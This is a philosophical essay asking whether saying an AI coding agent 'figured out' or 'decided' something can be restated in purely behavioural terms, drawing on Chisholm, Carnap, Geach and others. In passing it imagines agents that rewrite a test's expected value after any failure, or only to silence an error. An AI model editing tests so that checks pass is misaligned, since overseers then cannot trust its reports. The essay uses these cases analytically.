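# Can talk of AI systems "figuring out" or "deciding" be put in purely behavioural terms?

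## What does it mean to say that an AI system "figured out" or "decided" something in a thin sense?

An engineer reviewing an AI system's work might write, "The coding agent figured out that a test was broken and decided to repair it." If a colleague asks whether the program really figured anything out, the engineer may well answer that the two verbs are shorthand for how the program behaved and mean nothing mental. On this deflationary reading, a mental verb applied to a machine describes only some fact about behaviour or causes.

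Philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether mental language can be restated in purely behavioural terms, at first with people in mind. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and agents, have given the dispute a practical side. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) observe that the scientists who develop and evaluate these models often use mental language about them, for instance when they ask whether a model knows what it knows. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has systematically explored what such ascriptions mean, and they recommend taking the words literally until somebody offers a more plausible reading. An engineer who says "I only mean the behaviour" therefore needs to be able to restate the claim in behavioural terms.

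### What the agent does

A language model continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Software appends a probable token and feeds the longer sequence back in. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights, first so that it predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and later so that its outputs come closer to the ones people prefer. An "agent" is such a model plus ordinary software, including tools that the model's output can trigger.

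Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case. According to InfoQ (2026), a program starts each turn by assembling a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, and the input, which includes the user's message and information about the local files. The model often returns a tool call, such as a shell command, before it gives an answer. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the program then runs the command and appends the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

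In the engineer's story, a shop's software adds sales tax to a price. A test, a small program that checks another program's result, runs the software on a price of 100 and compares the total with 107, a figure somebody typed in when the tax was 7 per cent. The tax is now 8 per cent, so the test fails. The user reports the failure in a message. The model's first output is a call that runs the tests, and the program appends the result, "expected 107, got 108". The second output is a call that prints the file of tax rules, which contains the new rate. The third output is the words "the test still expects the old rate" and a call that changes 107 to 108. The tests run again and pass.

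Keeping to this level of description is harder than it looks. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says, while explaining why prompts grow and how many tokens a model can take at once, that "an agent could decide to make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn". This is easy to reword mechanically as "the output of a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls", and nobody reading for the engineering would miss the verb "decide". It is much less clear that the same is true of the engineer's sentence.

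### Three vocabularies

The engineer's two verbs, "figured out" and "decided", belong to intentional vocabulary, which describes a system by what its states are about or aimed at. ("Intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "on purpose".) The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides these states into two kinds by their direction of fit. Belief-like states are supposed to fit the world, and a belief is false if the world is otherwise. With desire-like states, the world is supposed to come to fit the state, and the desire is unsatisfied until it does. Either kind has a content, for example that the test is broken. The engineer's sentence involves both kinds, since figuring something out leaves one with a belief about how things are and deciding leaves one with an intention about how they are to be.

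Behavioural terms describe a system's inputs, its outputs, and its dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. An example of a behavioural statement is "When the prompt contains a failed comparison and a rule that agrees with the program's figure, the agent tends to output an edit to the test." It doesn't describe what happens between the prompt and the edit.

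Causal terms let us describe what happens inside the network. We can say that a pattern of activity in the middle layers raised the probability of the tokens that made up the edit, but not what the pattern was about. It is easy to start making claims about the latter without noticing. Millière and Buckner discuss experiments on grammatical number in which researchers find a pattern of activity that correlates with plural subjects and show that changing the pattern changes the verb the model produces. All of this can be stated in causal terms. But Millière and Buckner point out that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong, and correlation plus causal influence does not yet supply a standard for being wrong. Anyone who writes that the pattern "misrepresented the subject as plural" has gone back to intentional vocabulary.

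### Translation, replacement, stipulation

"I only mean the behaviour" can express three different claims, and they call for different evidence.

One is translation, the claim that the engineer's sentence already has a behavioural meaning, which a careful paraphrase would make explicit. This is a claim about language, so a single possible case can refute it. If the paraphrase could be true of an agent while "figured out that the test was broken" was false of it, the two differ in meaning.

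Replacement is a more modest proposal. The original sentence may well mean more than the behavioural one, but we could use the behavioural one instead without losing anything we need. Grzankowski and colleagues offer a similar replacement for the term "cognitive bias", which they apply to language models. Anticipating the complaint that "cognitive" begs the question, they say they would happily speak of "unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal task-performance" instead. This seems a fair substitute, but although it drops the mental word, it still implies a purpose, because performance is "optimal" only relative to a task that somebody has to set.

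A speaker can stipulate a thinner sense of the verb by saying, "By 'decided' I mean only that the output contained this tool call when it could have contained another." Counterexamples can't refute this, because it only states how the speaker will use the word. A problem arises if the speaker or a reader later draws a conclusion that only the old sense supports, such as that the agent had some reason for the call.

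A thinner sense also need not be behavioural. Grzankowski and colleagues borrow an account from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which to believe something is to have an inner state with that content and with the causal powers that everyday psychology attributes to beliefs. They call this an "F-belief" and suggest that a model might have F-beliefs even if human belief involves a good deal more. One objection they consider is that if "belief" just means whatever satisfies these conditions, it is trivial that a system which satisfies them has beliefs. They reply that the conditions are not arbitrary, because they pick out a lean but genuinely mental kind of state. That may be right, but then F-belief is of no use to an engineer who means nothing mental, because its definition includes content and its defenders count it as part of a mind.

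All three claims differ from the denial that AI systems have minds. The terminology can be confusing because Grzankowski and colleagues call that denial "deflationism". A deflationary reading is about what the engineer's sentence means, whereas the denial is about the machine. Someone who accepts the translation claim should say that the agent literally figured it out, because on that view figuring something out is just behaving in that way. Someone who denies that machines have minds may hold that "figured out" keeps its full ordinary meaning and that the engineer's sentence is therefore false. Someone who stipulates a thin sense may have no opinion about machine minds.

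Saying that the agent only predicted the next token is not a paraphrase either. That is true of the episode with the tax rate, but it would be just as true if the agent had missed the fault, deleted the test or given an irrelevant answer, so it cannot replace a sentence that reports a particular success. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the objective on which engineers trained a system as a complete account of what the system does.

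### "Figure out"

If the test was fine and the software was at fault, the agent did not figure out that the test was broken. It may have concluded this, or announced it. Linguists call "figure out" factive because the "that" clause after it has to be true. Anand and Korotkova, in *Facts, intentions, questions*, group "figure out" with "discover", "find out" and "learn" as come-to-know verbs. On their account, a statement that *x* comes to know *p* at time *t* is defined only if *p* is true and *x* did not believe *p* at any time before *t*. The second requirement explains why it sounds wrong to say that the children were sure I was asleep and then learned that I was asleep.

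Together, the two requirements explain why we can say that someone is trying to figure out whether a test is broken, but not that they are trying to figure out *that* it is broken. On Anand and Korotkova's analysis, anyone who intends an outcome must already believe whatever that outcome presupposes. "Figure out that the test is broken" presupposes both that the test is broken and that the agent did not believe this earlier. An agent who intended to figure this out would therefore have to believe now that the test is broken and also not believe it until later, which is impossible. With "whether", the agent intends only to learn the true answer and need not believe any particular answer beforehand. This explanation matters more for a deflationary reading than the contrast itself, because it depends on what the agent believes and when. A behavioural account of "figure out" would have to explain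 the same pattern without referring to belief.

Factivity is less settled in the literature than in textbooks. Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?*, note that researchers disagree about which properties define the class and are unsure whether particular verbs have them. For the engineer's sentence, it is enough that a speaker who learns that the test was fine has to take "figured out" back.

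Truth and novelty are not enough, because an agent might hit on the right answer by luck. The same two linguists, Krotkova and Anand, propose in *Today I learned* that verbs of this family presuppose a course of events: the subject starts out agnostic, acquires evidence, deliberates, changes its belief at a particular moment, and ends in a new state of belief. The verbs also differ in the kind of evidence they allow. Someone who sees a rat scurry away and reasons back to its cause has discovered, or found out, that there are rats in the house, but has not *noticed* it, because "notice" applies to perception, not inference. "Figure out" surely belongs with inference. We use it to report success at the end of the right sort of process.

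In the tax rate example, the record at least has events in the right order, with the failed comparison and the tax rules appearing before the edit. But that order could be accidental, since an agent that changes the expected figure whenever any test fails would have made the same edit. Millière and Buckner warn of a similar problem with benchmarks, where language models can be right for the wrong reasons, either because the questions were in the training data or because a superficial pattern correlates with the correct answers.

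### "Decide"

"Decide" appears in two constructions. With a "that" clause, it works much like "conclude". *Question agnosticism and change of state* (White and Rawlins, 2019) treats it as a verb that reports a change of state, takes both "that" and "whether" clauses, and does not require the "that" clause to be true. An agent could decide that the test was broken and be mistaken. The engineer's phrase "decided to repair it" uses the practical construction, which reports a choice about what to do.

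Philosophers of action disagree about what such a choice consists in. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, reports that many of them take deciding to be a momentary action. He quotes Alfred Mele's version, on which to decide to do something is "to form—actively—an intention" to do it. Galen Strawson instead thinks that most decisions happen to us, as a kind of "distinctively rational reflex". The dispute bears on responsibility, but it doesn't change what a paraphrase of "decided" has to capture. On either view, the agent ends up with an intention, which has a content and an aim.

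A decision also implies alternatives. One of Shepherd's examples is the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot with six seconds left in a final and decided not to take it. This decision is hard to capture in behavioural terms, since a player who never saw the opening would not have shot either. Similarly, if the agent leaves a broken test alone, the record may fit an agent that decided to leave it equally as well as one whose processing never considered whether to fix it.

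One could try to capture the alternatives with a function. Shepherd discusses a theory by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that represents how a person is disposed to decide as a function from the available options to a choice. The function by itself seems acceptable to a behaviourist, but the theory derives it from a preference order that depends on the person's motivating reasons. These are propositions that, if true of an option, may influence how the person ranks it. Deliberation can change which reasons motivate the person, and so change the disposition. The theory therefore explains the disposition by reasons that have content.

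A decision requires an aim as well as alternatives. Shepherd imagines a system that can call up and recombine representations without any prompting from its surroundings, but does so at random. On his account, its mind wanders at most; it does not deliberate, because deliberation is driven by a goal. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports broad agreement that intentional action is closely connected with acting for reasons. If somebody decided to do something, we can ask what the purpose was. That question has no answer when a random number generator picks between two tool calls, even though there are alternatives.

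The aim probably does not have to be the agent's own. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Patrick Butlin on which a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help to achieve a goal over several steps. They think that many systems built on language models arguably qualify, although designers supply most of the goals. That seems enough for the engineer's sentence, since people also decide things in pursuit of aims that their employers gave them.

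### "Determine" and "access"

A writer who is uneasy about "figured out" may choose a word that sounds more technical, most often "determine" or "access". But both words have a mental sense as well as a causal one.

"Determine" can mean either "fix" or "find out". Millière and Buckner use the first sense when they write that a network's transformation of input into output is "determined by" its architecture and its weights. Dietrich and List use it even in a theory about human choice, where a person's reasons, together with how the person weighs them, determine an order of preference. In "the agent determined that the test was broken", however, the verb is close to a synonym of "figured out". A "that" clause is a fairly reliable sign of this mental sense, but a "whether" clause occurs with both. The figure typed into the test determines whether the test passes, because the result depends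 on that figure. An engineer can also determine whether the test passes, meaning discover the result.

Here is how a speaker can slide from the one sense to the other:

- The failed comparison determined the agent's next output.
- The agent determined its next output from the failed comparison.
- The agent determined from the failed comparison that the test was out of date.

The first statement is causal, and an experiment could support it by changing the comparison and checking whether the output changes. The second makes the agent the subject, which is still defensible because the processing that fixed the output took place inside the agent. The third requires the test to be out of date, and it implies that the agent had adequate evidence for this and formed a new belief. The experiment showed none of that, even though the output did consist of words to that effect. Similarly, we can naturally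 say that a coin sorter determines the slot from a coin's diameter. If a worthless disc of the right size drops into the slot for euros, the machine has still determined a slot, but it has not determined that the disc is a euro.

The shift between two meanings of "access" is harder to notice. An agent has access to the file of tax rules if the file is there and the permissions are right, but it accesses the file only when a command opens it. The same distinction applies inside the network. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a feature off a model's activity. This shows that the information is available there, but the model may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to interfere with the activity. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing the information about grammatical number impaired the model's subject-verb agreement.

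Another example is the well-known failure of language models to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so lacks "unmediated access to representations of individual letters". The causal part of this explanation is that the input arrives in chunks. They also compare the failure to a perceptual limitation. The comparison may be a good one, but it is an argument about minds, and the word "access" isn't enough to support it.

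In the engineer's story, the slide would be: the tax rules were in the prompt, so the agent had access to the fact that the rate had changed; it accessed that fact; so it knew. The meaning of "access" changes at "the fact that", because a command can retrieve a file but not a fact. People have access to a fact when they are in a position to reason from it, and the engineer's colleague originally asked whether the agent was in that position.

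### Five conditions for a good paraphrase

These features of the verbs set five conditions on any sentence used in place of "The coding agent figured out that a test was broken and decided to repair it." How strictly they apply depends on what is claimed for the sentence. A translation must meet all five in every possible case. Someone who proposes a replacement may give one up, provided they say what is lost and why it does not matter for the purpose at hand. A stipulated sense need not meet any, but whoever stipulates it is no longer entitled to draw the inferences that the old sense supported.

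1. The paraphrase requires the truth of what the agent figured out. Suppose that the tax is still 7 per cent and the file of rules contains a typing error. The prompt and the outputs could then be the same, token for token, and the agent would have figured out nothing. No statement about its inputs and outputs alone can register the difference. Adding "and the test was broken" is a cheap remedy and a perfectly legitimate one, though it does nothing for the next condition.

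2. It excludes lucky guesses. The agent that rewrites the expected figure after every failure is right this time, and the test really was broken. One episode of behaviour does not tell it apart from an agent that figured the matter out, so the paraphrase has to take in either what the agent would do in other cases or how the output came about.

3. It respects the way in which the agent represents a thing. The broken test may also be the oldest file in the project. If the agent edited the test, then it edited the oldest file in the project. But if it figured out that the test was broken, it does not follow that it figured out that the oldest file in the project was broken, since nothing in its processing need have had to do with the age of files. Ordinary statements about behaviour and causes let such substitutions through and the original blocks them, a peculiarity from which the philosopher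 Roderick Chisholm made one of his tests for intentional sentences.

4. It keeps the link between decisions and aims. Changing 107 to 108 repairs the test. It also makes an error message go away. An agent that aimed only at the second result would have produced the same edit, and "decided to repair it" would be false of that agent. How far causal terms can preserve the link is open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article describes a dominant view, owed largely to Donald Davidson, on which the beliefs and desires that are someone's reasons for acting also cause the action. An older view, under the influence of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, is that to give a reason is to make sense of an action and not to name its cause. If the older view is right, even a complete list of causes would leave the reason out.

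5. It supports the same expectations about new situations. Someone who accepts the engineer's sentence will expect the agent to leave a test alone when the software is at fault, and to point to the tax rate if a user asks what was wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues press this against purely mechanical explanations. If a model passes a Sally-Anne task, in which it has to predict where a character with a false belief will look for an object, the hypothesis that it can keep track of beliefs leads one to expect success on other tasks of that kind, whereas "it predicts the next token" fits any result. The machine may of course disappoint the expectation. Language models that solved an old riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be the boy's mother went on giving that answer when users changed the story so that the mother was the parent who had died. But this condition grades the paraphrase and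 not the machine. If "figured out" leads people to expect too much of an agent, a faithful paraphrase will lead them to expect too much as well, and someone who wants a sentence with safer implications is asking for a replacement.

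## Can each of these verbs be translated by itself into statements about behaviour?

Logical behaviourism is the thesis that statements about minds mean the same as statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Several philosophers held this view about people in the 1930s and 1940s, and an engineer who offers "I only mean the behaviour" as a translation is making the same claim about a machine. In its original form, the thesis was that each mental term has its own behavioural equivalent, which contains no other mental term. If this had worked for "figure out" and "decide", the engineer could simply cite their behavioural equivalents.

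### Excitement, toothache and brittle glass

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1932), in *Psychology in Physical Language*, compared "A is excited" with "The wooden support is firm". Calling the support firm means that it has a structure that doesn't visibly give way under a light load. Carnap argued that calling A excited likewise means that A's body has a certain structure. We identify that structure by A's fast pulse and breathing and by A's dispositions to react, for instance with agitated movements or "vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers to questions". We can do this without knowing the physiology, just as we can call the support firm without knowing the wood's microscopic structure.

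Carnap's reason was a theory of meaning on which a sentence's content cannot go beyond what we can test about it. We can test another person's excitement only by what their body does. He treated speech the same way. If A tells us that he was angry yesterday, the sounds are physical events that we may use as evidence about the state of A's body. On this view, the agent's output "the test still expects the old rate" would be more behaviour, with no special authority as evidence of what went on before it.

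Carl Hempel gave the best-known translation in a 1935 paper, published in English in 1949. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he took "Paul has a toothache" to abbreviate a list of test sentences, including "Paul weeps and makes gestures of such and such kinds" and one saying that Paul, when asked what the matter is, utters the words "I have a toothache". Such translations have difficulty describing speech purely as behaviour. An answer is "factually unsatisfactory" only if it is about something and wrong about it, and a description of sound waves doesn't capture that. Hempel avoids this problem by quoting Paul's exact words, but his test sentence is then false if Paul has a toothache but speaks only French or is hiding the pain from his mother.

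Gilbert Ryle's account in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is looser than Hempel's. He compared explaining an action by a motive to saying that a glass broke because it was brittle, rather than because a stone hit it. "Brittle" does not name an event that came before the breaking. He thought mental words work the same way, except that "brittle" covers one kind of response while "know" and "believe" cover indefinitely many. In another comparison, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that calling a bird's flight south "migrating" tells "a more pregnant story" about the flight without adding a second process behind it. Many engineers probably mean something close to this when they say that an agent "figured out" a fault. But it is not a translation of Hempel's kind, because the list of responses is open-ended by design and so never yields a finished sentence that could replace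 the original.

On these models, "figured out that the test was broken" would translate roughly as "the test was broken, and from some point in the run the agent was disposed to change the expected figure, to answer 'the figure is out of date' if asked what was wrong, to leave the program's own tax code alone, and so on." "Decided to repair it" would become a disposition to keep issuing commands until the expected figure agreed with the tax rules. Neither translation contains a mental verb, but whether the first can be completed without one depends on what "and so on" has to cover.

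### Chisholm's three marks

Roderick Chisholm (1957) argued against such translations in the last chapter of *Perceiving*. He started from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's claim that mental phenomena are directed at objects that need not exist, and that nothing physical is like this. Chisholm turned this claim into three tests for sentences. A simple sentence that passes any one of them counts as intentional.

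1. Existence. The sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything it applies to. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes, since he could have looked whether or not there were any. "Diogenes sits in his tub" requires a tub.
2. Truth. The sentence contains a clause that states a proposition, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. James can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are.
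3. Substitution. Replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can turn the sentence from true to false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people did not know in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

"Figured out that the test was broken" fails the truth test because "figured out" is factive, meaning that the sentence implies the test was broken. It passes the substitution test, as the example of the project's oldest file showed. Chisholm introduces the substitution test specifically for such verbs, giving "know", "see" and "perceive" as examples.

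"Decide" passes different tests in different constructions. "The agent decided that the test was broken" passes the truth test. "The agent decided to delete a duplicate file" passes the existence test, since an agent can decide this in a project that contains no duplicates. "The agent decided to change the test" passes the substitution test. Even if that test is also the new trainee's only example of how to write one, it doesn't follow that the agent decided to change the trainee's only example.

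A sentence can meet a test without being about a mind. If we count "whether" clauses, the causal use of "determine" meets the truth test. For example, "The figure typed into the test determines whether the test passes" doesn't imply that the test passes or that it fails, and neither does its denial. But we can easily rewrite this as "If the figure equals the program's total, the test passes, and otherwise it fails." Chisholm allows for such cases. He claims that we can describe anything that is not psychological without intentional sentences, but that to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we need either intentional sentences or special terms we would use for nothing else.

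The clause about special terms rules out translations that rely on phrases invented for the purpose. Chisholm remarks that instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, we could say that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence passes none of the three tests, but only because somebody coined the phrase to avoid them. An AI team that reports that its agent entered a "fault-positive state" has done the same, unless it can also describe the state in terms it would use for a pump or a bridge.

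### The cash register and the aunt

Some sentences that describe machines in mental terms can be translated into statements about behaviour. Chisholm's example is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12". He thinks anyone who says this means only that pressing the keys marked 7 and 5 produces a slip marked 12.

The engineer's story includes an example like the cash register. The program that ran the test printed "expected 107, got 108", and the agent's output included the words "the test still expects the old rate". The verb "expect" is harmless here, because a test that expects 107 is one that passes if the program returns 107 and fails if it returns anything else.

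Chisholm thought that, for people and animals too, "expect" was the mental verb most likely to be translatable into behavioural terms, and he tried to translate it. Events can satisfy an expectation or upset it. So we might say that someone expects an event if he is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if the event occurred, or disrupted if and only if it did not. "Fulfilled" could stand for what psychologists call reinforcement, and "disrupted" for surprise or shock. This may be adequate for a dog that has learned that a bell precedes food.

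Suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. By the definition, he is in a state that meeting her there would fulfil, or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But he might meet her and take her for someone else, in which case nothing is fulfilled, or he might take a stranger for his aunt and be content. To exclude these cases, we have to say that Jones *takes* the person to be his aunt. He might also be at the railway station but think it is the bus terminal. Meeting his aunt would then surprise him, and not meeting her would be what he expected, so we have to add what he *believes* about where he is. If his visit is short and he isn't much concerned about her, he may feel nothing either way, so we add that he *looks for* her. Even then, her absence may not trouble him if he is busy satisfying a stronger desire, so we have to mention his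 other desires too. Each addition is reasonable, but each brings back a verb of the kind that the definition was supposed to remove.

The same difficulties arise with agents as with Jones. After the edit, we might say that the agent expects the tests to pass, and mean that it will stop and report success if they pass and issue more commands if they don't. But the software may cut off the end of the printout, so that the tests pass and the agent carries on as though they had failed. Or the agent may have confused two folders and be running the tests in the unrepaired copy, where a pass should lead to more commands. Or the user may interrupt with something more urgent, so that the agent drops the matter. We would naturally say that the agent took the printout to show a failure in the first case, believed it was in the other folder in the second, and gave priority to another aim in the third.

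The cash register is much easier to paraphrase because only one kind of output, the slip, shows that it "knows" the sum, and only one kind of input calls for that output. The register also has no competing aims that could lead it to withhold the slip. It may fail to produce one because a key has jammed or the paper has run out, but we can describe these failures without mentioning anything mental. The paraphrase also keeps every inference we cared about, since nobody who says that the register knows that 7 and 5 are 12 expects it to spot a wrong total on a handwritten bill. Much ordinary software is like this. If a simple spam filter "decides" that a message is junk, we can just say that it moves every message with a score above a threshold to another folder. The coding agent, by contrast, can use the fact that the test is out of date in an edit, a summary, an answer or a choice of which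 file to open next, and whether it does any of these depends on what else it is working towards.

### Defining belief by what a system says

If we translate "figured out" into a statement about the sentences a language model is disposed to output, we still have to explain what makes those sentences mean what they do. On such a translation, the agent figured out that the test was broken if the test was broken and the agent was disposed to output a sentence that says so. Chisholm discusses an early version of this idea by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, on which a man believes that there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences containing words that designate unicorns. But "*Einhorn* designates unicorns" implies neither that there are unicorns nor that there aren't, so it passes the existence test itself. Marks and noises designate things only because people use them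 to do so, and we still have to describe that use in behavioural terms.

Carnap tried to do this for the verb "means" in 1955. He proposed that a word's meaning for a speaker is the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. This willingness seems observable, since we can point at an object, ask, and see whether the speaker assents. Chisholm imagines a German speaker, Karl, who mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when asked "Hund?". By Carnap's definition, the fox meets the condition for Karl's word "Hund", so the word would be true of at least one fox. But "Hund" means dog, and Karl applied it to the fox only because he mistook the animal for one.

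Requiring only that objects meet the condition more often than not doesn't solve the problem. If this is the only fox that Karl ever comes across, the definition implies that it does not meet the condition for his word "Fuchs". If he believes in unicorns, and the one time he thinks he sees a unicorn it is really a horse, then the horse meets the condition for "Einhorn". The obvious repair is to require that Karl *believe* that the object meets the condition. Carnap conceded in a reply that "designates" has to be defined by means of "believes", which ended the plan to define belief by means of words. Mistakes like Karl's are a problem for behavioural and causal theories of content in general.

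Hans Reichenbach looked for a bodily state rather than words. As Chisholm paraphrases him, someone takes a thing to be a dog if he is in a state that he is in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. One such state is being alive, so any living person is always taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach then required *all* the neural properties that a person must have whenever a dog stimulates his senses. On this version, nobody can have a dog in plain view and fail to take it for one. The same problem arises if we define "the agent took the test to be broken" as the network being in a state that it is in whenever its prompt contains a broken test. If any such state counts, being switched on is enough, and if all of them are required, the agent can never overlook a broken test.

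### What a believer does depends on what it wants

Peter Geach raised a more general difficulty in *Mental Acts* (1957). How people act on a belief depends on what they want, and how they act on a desire depends on what they believe. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry, and someone who wants to stay dry takes one only if he thinks rain is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example that arriving at the dentist's at two o'clock can be part of believing that I have an appointment then only if I also want to be on time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mutual dependence the "intentional circle" and considers it the most influential of the technical arguments against logical behaviourism.

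Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) applies his definitions to AI systems. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, and the rest of one's beliefs, were true. If we replace "beliefs" in the definition of desire with its own definition, the word "desires" appears, and replacing that brings back "beliefs". However many times we do this, the definition never contains only behavioural terms.

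The phrase about the rest of one's beliefs is necessary. Chisholm criticises a definition by R. B. Braithwaite on which, roughly, a man believes a proposition if he acts in a way that will tend to satisfy his wishes if the proposition is true and will not if it is false. People have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and correctly believing that the water at the bottom is deep, yet their action did not tend to satisfy that wish. Presumably they also had false beliefs about the fall, so any definition has to take a person's other beliefs into account.

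Stalnaker's definitions fail as a way of saying "decided" without mentioning anything mental, but this is no objection to them as a theory of belief and desire. On such theories, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read them, a system has beliefs and desires if its dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. They argue that existing agents built on language models meet this condition.

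Suppose the user's message to the coding agent ends with "Don't change any tests". The agent runs the tests, prints the file of tax rules and stops. It may well have figured out that the test was broken, but it lacks the disposition to change 107 to 108, which was the main part of our translation. We could restore that disposition by adding the condition "if it has no aim that conflicts with changing the test", but then the definition of "figure out" contains the notion of an aim.

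A defender of the translation can give a reply that would not be available for a person. The instruction is a string of characters in the prompt, so the translation can say that the agent is disposed to change the figure unless the prompt contains "Don't change any tests". In the agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, even the goals are sentences in a text file. A rule like this may be good enough as a replacement for one product with a fixed set of instructions, but it fails as a translation because an unlimited number of other strings would have the same effect. "Just report back", "The quality team owns that folder" and "I'll do the tests myself tonight" could each prevent the edit. These strings all give a reason to leave the tests alone, and that is a fact about what they mean. The agent's restraint may also come from its training and correspond to no string in the prompt.

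Engineers can test what the silent agent would have done by restarting it from the same point with the instruction deleted. But without the instruction the agent may go through the test file more thoroughly, so if it now edits the test, it may have figured out something that it never figured out in the first run. Asking the agent "Was anything wrong with the test?" has the same defect, because the question adds new text to the prompt and the model may work out the answer only at that point. To say that the agent figured something out is to say that something happened by a certain time in the actual run. Reruns and questions show what would happen in other runs, which is good evidence of what happened in the actual run but is not the same fact.

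### "Under normal conditions"

A common response to awkward cases is to restrict the translation to normal conditions, which works for some of them. A completely paralysed man may want to move without being disposed to, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a behaviourist can say that wanting to move is being disposed to move *if able*. Severed nerves and doses of curare are physical causes of paralysis, so we can list them without mentioning the mind. Similarly, we can describe an agent's inability to edit the test file in terms of file permissions.

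An instruction not to edit, by contrast, is not abnormal, and in some companies it may well be the rule. If "normal" means "usual", we are back to judging by what happens more often than not, which did not work for Karl's words. If it means "when the agent has no reason to hold back", it contains the notion of a reason. The clause works when the agent can't act, but fails when the agent can act and has an aim that counts against doing so.

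Philosophers who study dispositions have a more sophisticated version of the same reply. A fragile glass remains fragile even if a sorcerer stands ready to put a protective coating on it whenever something is about to hit it, so a disposition can be present even if the response would never occur. Similarly, someone who believes something might be disposed to assert it when asked, even in circumstances where he would keep quiet. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser (2020) grants that this may remove the counterexamples but thinks it misses their point, which is that it is part of the nature of belief that people keep their beliefs to themselves when they do not want to speak. An analysis that treats desire as outside interference therefore leaves out part of its subject.

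The comparison with the glass supports his view. Someone can understand fragility without ever having heard of sorcerers, but could hardly understand belief without knowing that believers want things.

Schlosser himself thinks we can escape the circle by defining several states together by their causes and effects, but that means bringing in inner states and no longer translating the verbs one at a time.

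### Is a pane of glass directed at breaking?

U. T. Place, a British philosopher sympathetic to behaviourism, questioned whether Chisholm's tests pick out anything mental. C. B. Martin and K. Pfeifer had argued in 1986 that physical dispositions satisfy all the usual criteria of intentionality. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, checked the criteria against two sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". Joe may never eat an apple, and the pane may never break. Joe need not want an apple of any particular size, and the pane is not liable to break at any particular time or into any particular number of pieces. So all dispositions are directed at something that may never exist, a feature Brentano had reserved for the mental.

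Place did not get the same result for all of Chisholm's tests. He set the truth test aside as contrived for such sentences and superfluous. He tried many times to construct an example about the glass that passed the substitution test, but a colleague, Mark Sainsbury, finally convinced him that none of them worked. This matters for "figure out that" because the substitution test is the one it passes.

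Place explains the substitution test differently. He argues that if changing the description can make a sentence false, this is a sign that the sentence quotes what somebody said or would say if asked. One of his examples is adapted from Donald Davidson. Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a man who doesn't know this, we cannot conclude that he is pleased that the bishop has returned. If Joe is a dog, we can, because a dog has no words for us to misreport.

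This account suits the coding agent fairly well. The agent output "the test still expects the old rate" and nothing about the age of any file, so a behaviourist could point to its words to explain why one description fits and the other doesn't. But indirect quotation preserves the sense of what somebody said, not the exact words, so we need to know when two outputs mean the same thing, which was the difficulty with Karl. The account also explains little when the agent is told not to report its findings. And Geach's circle remains even if Place is right about directedness, because we can specify when a pane of glass will break, but not what a believer will do, without mentioning desires.

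### Settling for less than a translation

Carnap and Hempel gave up logical behaviourism when they gave up the theory of meaning behind it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they came to think that psychological terms work like the theoretical terms of physics, which observation supports only loosely and in combination. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1968) describes how the thesis was weakened over thirty years to the claim that statements about minds *entail* some statements about behaviour because of what the mental words mean, although the entailments may not add up to a translation. An engineer could accept this weaker claim and hold that "figured out" commits the speaker to something about what the agent would do. But the sentence may well mean more than that, and "I only mean the behaviour" is then no longer a report of its meaning.

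Chisholm took the failure of the translation as some support for Brentano. W. V. Quine agreed that it fails, but in section 45 of *Word and Object* (1960) he treated this as a reason to keep the intentional idiom out of strict science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his complaint was that talk of belief and desire is logically too irregular for science to salvage. He did not object to terms merely because they lacked behavioural definitions, since he held that science always makes do with partial criteria.

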